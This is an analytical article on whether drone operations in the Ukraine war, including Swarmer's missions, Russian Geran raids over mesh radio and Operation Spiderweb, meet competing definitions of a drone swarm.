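Swarmer's trench mission may not pass Kupriienko's test. One drone scouts for two bombers, which may have no route to follow if Russian soldiers shoot the scout down before it has mapped one. Kupriienko says the surviving drones redistribute the work when one is lost, but a group of three with only one scout has limited ability to do that. The mission could therefore meet the 2018 definition of a swarm but not Swarmer's own.

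Bob Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, told the Journal that the missions fell short of what many would consider a full swarm, which might be hundreds of drones moving together and reacting autonomously. He added that "even a small level of autonomous teaming would be impressive". His objection is largely about size, which Kallenborn deliberately left out of his definition, so the two could agree on all the facts of the trench mission and still disagree about whether to call it a swarm.

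Kallenborn told the Journal that people had talked for decades about swarms' potential to change warfare, but that until now swarms had been "more prophecy than reality". Four years earlier he had called Israel's drones over Gaza "a true drone swarm", and in 2024 he still wrote that only Israel had used a swarm in combat. The statements are compatible if he meant that one small operation had not changed warfare but that routine use might. Still, if he had been confident about Gaza, he would probably have mentioned it as an exception. The Journal did mention it, adding that the Israeli military did not appear to have talked about swarming since and that some experts suspected problems with the technology.

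In July 2026, Tollast wrote in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that trials had demonstrated swarms "to an extent", but that nobody had used them "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. A Ukrainian specialist had described the combat swarm to him as "the holy grail". Tollast preferred to call the current technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", which is much the same as multi-drone control.

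This is consistent with a few units sending out three drones at a time, but hard to reconcile with 100,000 swarm missions. Sceptics would also have accepted groups of three long ago. Tollast cites a 2007 study which predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. He thinks 100 is possible today, and he warns against concluding from the lack of swarms in Ukraine that swarming has no value. Having one operator direct many drones saves labour whether or not the drones react to one another.

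Oleksandr Kamyshin, whom CBS News called the architect of Ukraine's drone programme, had given a similar assessment in an item dated 29 March 2026. Two AI-written summaries of the item report his words differently. According to one, he said that neither Ukraine nor Russia had fully mastered swarm technology. According to the other, he said that neither had achieved "fully autonomous" swarms, which would allow for less autonomous ones such as Swarmer's, where a person sets the zone and gives the command. In both summaries, he said that the two countries were close to deployment. Under either wording, he does not seem to have regarded what Ukrainian units were already flying as the finished technology.

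### The ministry's multi-drone control

On 6 November 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a cargo drone system already in use at the front (*Multi-drone control*, 2026). An operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the destination without GPS. The operator controls the whole group through one interface and steers each drone by hand only for the last few minutes of its flight.

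The "Da Vinci Wolves" assault battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry does not give the number of deliveries or say whether the battalion also received more drones, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the software. The ministry also calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, which is an overstatement. Flying without GPS protects them from GPS jamming, but the ministry says they rely on secure communications to navigate, and an enemy can try to jam those too.

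The ministry is right to avoid the word "swarm". Its system may do more of the flying than Swarmer's does on some missions, but one program plans all the routes, and the drones can avoid one another by keeping to them. Nothing in the description requires a drone to know what the others are doing, so if one crashed, the rest could deliver their cargo as planned. In the trench mission, by contrast, the loss of one bomber should change what the other does, because the software chooses between them in flight. The cargo system would come closer to Kallenborn's definition if it rerouted its drones in response to what one of them had encountered, but the ministry does not report that it does this.

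The two systems also differ in the final minutes of a mission. A cargo operator lands or unloads the drones by hand, one at a time, so the drones have nothing left to coordinate. Swarmer's drones coordinate at this stage, over the target. But two and a half years after Swarmer's software first went to the front, the ministry said it was working to scale up the cargo system.

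## Mass drone attacks described as swarms

Journalists writing about drone swarms in the Ukraine war usually mean much larger attacks than Swarmer's. Newsday wrote in 2026 that Russia was sending "swarms" of Shahed drones over Ukraine every night. The Week's *How drone warfare works* used the same word for Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 with drones hidden in trucks. Both are swarms in the broad sense, but people made nearly all the decisions.

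### Russia's Shahed and Geran raids

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian one-way attack drone, which destroys itself on its target. Russia began using it in Ukraine in September 2022 and now builds its own version, the Geran. According to *From Shahed to Geran* (2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the earliest Gerans followed a route programmed before launch and could not send information back. Planners chose the targets and routes, no pilot intervened after take-off, and the drones could not coordinate with one another.

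Most Gerans still fly this way, according to the Ukrainian writer Artem Veselov in *Drone Swarms* (August 2026). Russia builds thousands a month and launches them in the hundreds, mixed with decoys such as the Gerbera. It also varies their routes and altitudes, so that Ukrainian air defences face many targets at once and waste ammunition on drones without warheads. The drones follow a coordinated plan, which can make them appear from the ground to be coordinating with each other. Veselov knows of no public evidence that Shaheds allocate targets among themselves or take over the missions of downed drones.

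Russian planners learn from losses. In November 2023 a Geran drone was found with a 4G modem taped to its tail fin, and Ukrainian analysts thought it was meant to report the drone's position over Ukraine's mobile network. If the reports stopped, the Russians could infer that air defences were nearby and send later drones around them. One drone's loss would then affect what others did, as in a swarm, but people would make the change, and only for a later raid.

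Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, rejected the word "swarm" for these raids in a July 2026 interview with the defence publisher Janes. *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that he called them "combination attacks". At least once a week, Russia sent waves of Shahed-type drones together with jet-powered drones, ballistic missiles and radio-linked munitions. Pavlenko defined swarming as AI software that coordinates several drones to strike a target without an operator, and said Russia had not achieved it.

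That is stricter than Kallenborn's 2018 definition, which does not exclude an operator, so Pavlenko's "no" does not by itself rule out a swarm under that definition. His description of the raids is more useful. Russia launches hundreds of drones at once, but they do not arrive together after flying 200 kilometres, which gives the defenders time to react. Drones that shared their positions could adjust their speed to arrive together. He also said that Russia struggled to use more than ten piloted drones at once against a distant area.

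### Radio links between the drones

It has become harder to rule out calling these attacks swarms since the summer of 2025, when Russia began fitting Gerans with a Chinese mesh radio, the XK-F358. In a mesh network, each radio can pass on signals for the others. Michael Bohnert, a RAND researcher, compared this to a "bucket brigade" in the Kyiv Independent article *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026). A command travels from a ground station to the nearest drone, then from drone to drone until it reaches the one the operator wants to steer, and video travels back the same way. If one link fails, the signal can go through another neighbouring drone.

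Russia was using such networks to hunt Ukrainian trains by October 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025). CSIS found that Gerans of every series carried the radios by early 2026. The radios became more important in February 2026, when SpaceX blocked the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces had been using without authorization.

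In a September 2026 strike on a Kyiv business centre, two drones worked together over such a link. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, described the attack from footage Russia had released. A jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second jet drone circled at almost three kilometres, relaying the Geran's signal and filming the impact. Veselov thinks some decoys may also serve as relays.

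Many of Russia's drones now communicate with one another, which meets half of Kallenborn's definition of a swarm. The other half requires them to make group decisions based on that communication. Their radios jointly determine the path a message takes, but the operator still chooses where the drone goes. In one respect the network has made the Geran less like part of a swarm, since the 2022 model flew without a pilot and the networked one can have a pilot watching its camera.

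Beskrestnov's account of the drone circling over Kyiv does not show that it moved by itself to keep the Geran-5 in radio range. An operator could have placed it there, or it could have flown a preset circle. If it had moved by itself, the two drones would have counted as a small swarm.

Not everyone agrees that Russia lacks swarms. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), the military expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi said in May that Russia was introducing swarm technology and that its drones could change their routes in flight using mesh communication. He is probably right about the route changes, but an operator can order those over the same network. They would be evidence of a swarm only if the drones had worked out the new routes from data they exchanged. Six weeks later, Pavlenko, whose job is to disrupt such links, still saw no swarming.

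The mesh network brings Russia closer to a drone swarm. Militarnyi's *What is a Mesh Network and Its Role in the Military* calls distributed communications essential to developing swarms. Russia would still need software that makes group decisions and works under jamming, but it would not first have to put a new radio in every drone.

### Operation Spiderweb

Spiderweb depended even more on planning. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* (2025), Ukraine's security service prepared it for more than 18 months and smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia. The drones travelled in wooden cabins on cargo trucks, whose drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. The drivers parked near the air bases at set times, the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and 117 drones took off. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than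 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

The planners chose the bases, the launch points and the timing. They also studied old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums to find the weakest spots on each type. During the attack, pilots outside Russia flew the FPV drones over Russian mobile phone networks. Open-source autopilot software kept the drones stable when the signal lagged.

It is less clear what the drones did without their pilots. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* (2025) reported that if a drone lost its signal, its own vision system took over, recognised a bomber and steered the drone into it. CSIS thought such software had probably helped with aiming, but found no public confirmation that any drone had completed a strike autonomously.

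Even if some did, they would not be a swarm in Kallenborn's sense. Scientific American distinguishes a swarm from a mass launch by whether the drones can find targets without constant steering, but a drone can recognise a fuel tank through its own camera without any information about the other 116. Neither account describes one drone changing course because of another. Tollast, writing for RUSI, called the attack "swarm-like", which is fair if the term refers to the autopilots and machine vision, which a swarm would also need.

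Sharing information about which bombers were already burning might have helped the drones spread their attacks across more aircraft. Ukraine's security service claimed 41 aircraft hit, or about one for every three drones launched. Lawfare reported that independent assessments had so far identified only about a dozen, or about one for every ten. Some drones must have missed, and the pilots may have deliberately sent several at one bomber. The pilots could also have spread the attacks by talking to each other, but whether they did is not public.

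Veselov uses Spiderweb to argue that an attack can have strategic effects without a swarm, because the intelligence can be in the plan. He argues more broadly that Russia has mass but not coordination, and Ukraine the reverse. This describes Russia's Gerans and Swarmer's small groups of drones well, but it fits the two countries less well. Ukraine also has plenty of mass without coordination, including Spiderweb and the long-range salvos that, as Veselov notes, people often call swarms. Neither country has shown mass and coordination in the same attack.

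### The same attack under two definitions

The broad use of "swarm" has official support. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), an explainer by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes a swarm as at least three drones that carry out missions cooperatively with little human attention. It includes drones that follow predefined flight paths, take orders from a ground station or a lead drone, or decide together from shared information. By this standard, a light show like Intel's is a simple swarm, and so is a Geran raid on preset routes.

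Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires much more of a swarm. In a 2025 article in The Cipher Brief, she described drones that coordinate without any human involved, so that "the swarm as a whole makes decisions about how to modify its operations". If the enemy shoots one down, another might take its place. The group might also discover air defences and send some drones to draw their fire, opening a gap for the rest.

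Suppose Russia sends 100 drones on fixed routes against ten power stations, ten to each. Ukraine shoots down 30, including all ten heading for one station, and the other 70 fly on to the remaining nine. This attack is a swarm under GAO's definition. It even fits GAO's point that swarms can keep going after losing drones, but only because no drone depended on any other. For Pettyjohn it is not a swarm, because none of the surviving drones switched to the station that was spared.

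If seven of the survivors had noticed the loss and turned towards the tenth station, the attack would have been a swarm under both definitions. The defenders would still have shot down 30 drones and faced the other 70. If an operator had redirected the seven by radio instead, GAO would count the attack as a centrally controlled swarm, but Pettyjohn and Kallenborn would not, because the drones did not make the decision. Russia's mesh network makes this kind of attack easier.

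The broad definition of a swarm works well enough for a radar crew, which has to track 100 drones whether or not they coordinate with each other. It is a poor guide to stopping them because it does not cover whether the remaining drones can replace those shot down. If they can, shooting down every drone headed for a target does not protect it.

### Large effects without swarms

Kallenborn claimed in his essay that swarms could "revolutionize the dynamics of conflict". Pettyjohn examined the first year and a half of the Ukraine war in CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) and concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield without revolutionizing war. The drones were not broadly networked, and most still had human pilots. They worked in "stacks rather than swarms", with several operators coordinating different drones through software and ordinary communications. For example, Russian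 ZALA surveillance drones found Ukrainian howitzers for Lancet munitions to destroy.

Some of this is now out of date. Russia has networked its Gerans, and a few Ukrainian units have flown drones that coordinate their own attacks. The effects have also grown. Small explosive drones now cause about 80% of battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent. In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment argued that trends in Ukraine, taken together, did amount to a revolution in military affairs. Those trends included cheap precision weapons in large numbers, the difficulty of moving forces, and networked warfare, none of which requires drones that decide as a group.

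This does not refute Kallenborn, who said that swarms could transform war, not that only swarms could. But it weakens his case for them, because armies have obtained some of the benefits he expected using drones that do not make decisions as a group. The ZALA and Lancet already pair a sensor drone with an attack drone, with people coordinating the two, and the Gerbera is a cheap decoy that draws fire.

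Hardening against jamming has also differed from the forecast. CNAS found that both sides had mostly bought more cheap drones instead of protecting commercial ones, since replacing losses cost less. Russia did harden the Geran, increasing its satellite-navigation antenna elements from four in 2023 to as many as 16 in 2025. That protects each drone's navigation, whereas Kallenborn was mainly worried about the links between drones. Both countries have had strong reasons to try whatever works, and so far they have launched far more drones than they have equipped to coordinate. Coordination may be rare because it is difficult, rather than because it is useless.

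CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimated that Shaheds cost about $35,000 each and hit their targets less than 10% of the time, which leaves room for improvement. Nobody has shown that communication would make Shaheds almost 50% more effective, as it did for the drones in Williams's simulation. If it did, Russia would need about 50% more drones to get the same result without it, so coordination would be worth up to about $17,500 extra per drone. It might be worth more, because Tollast cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones.
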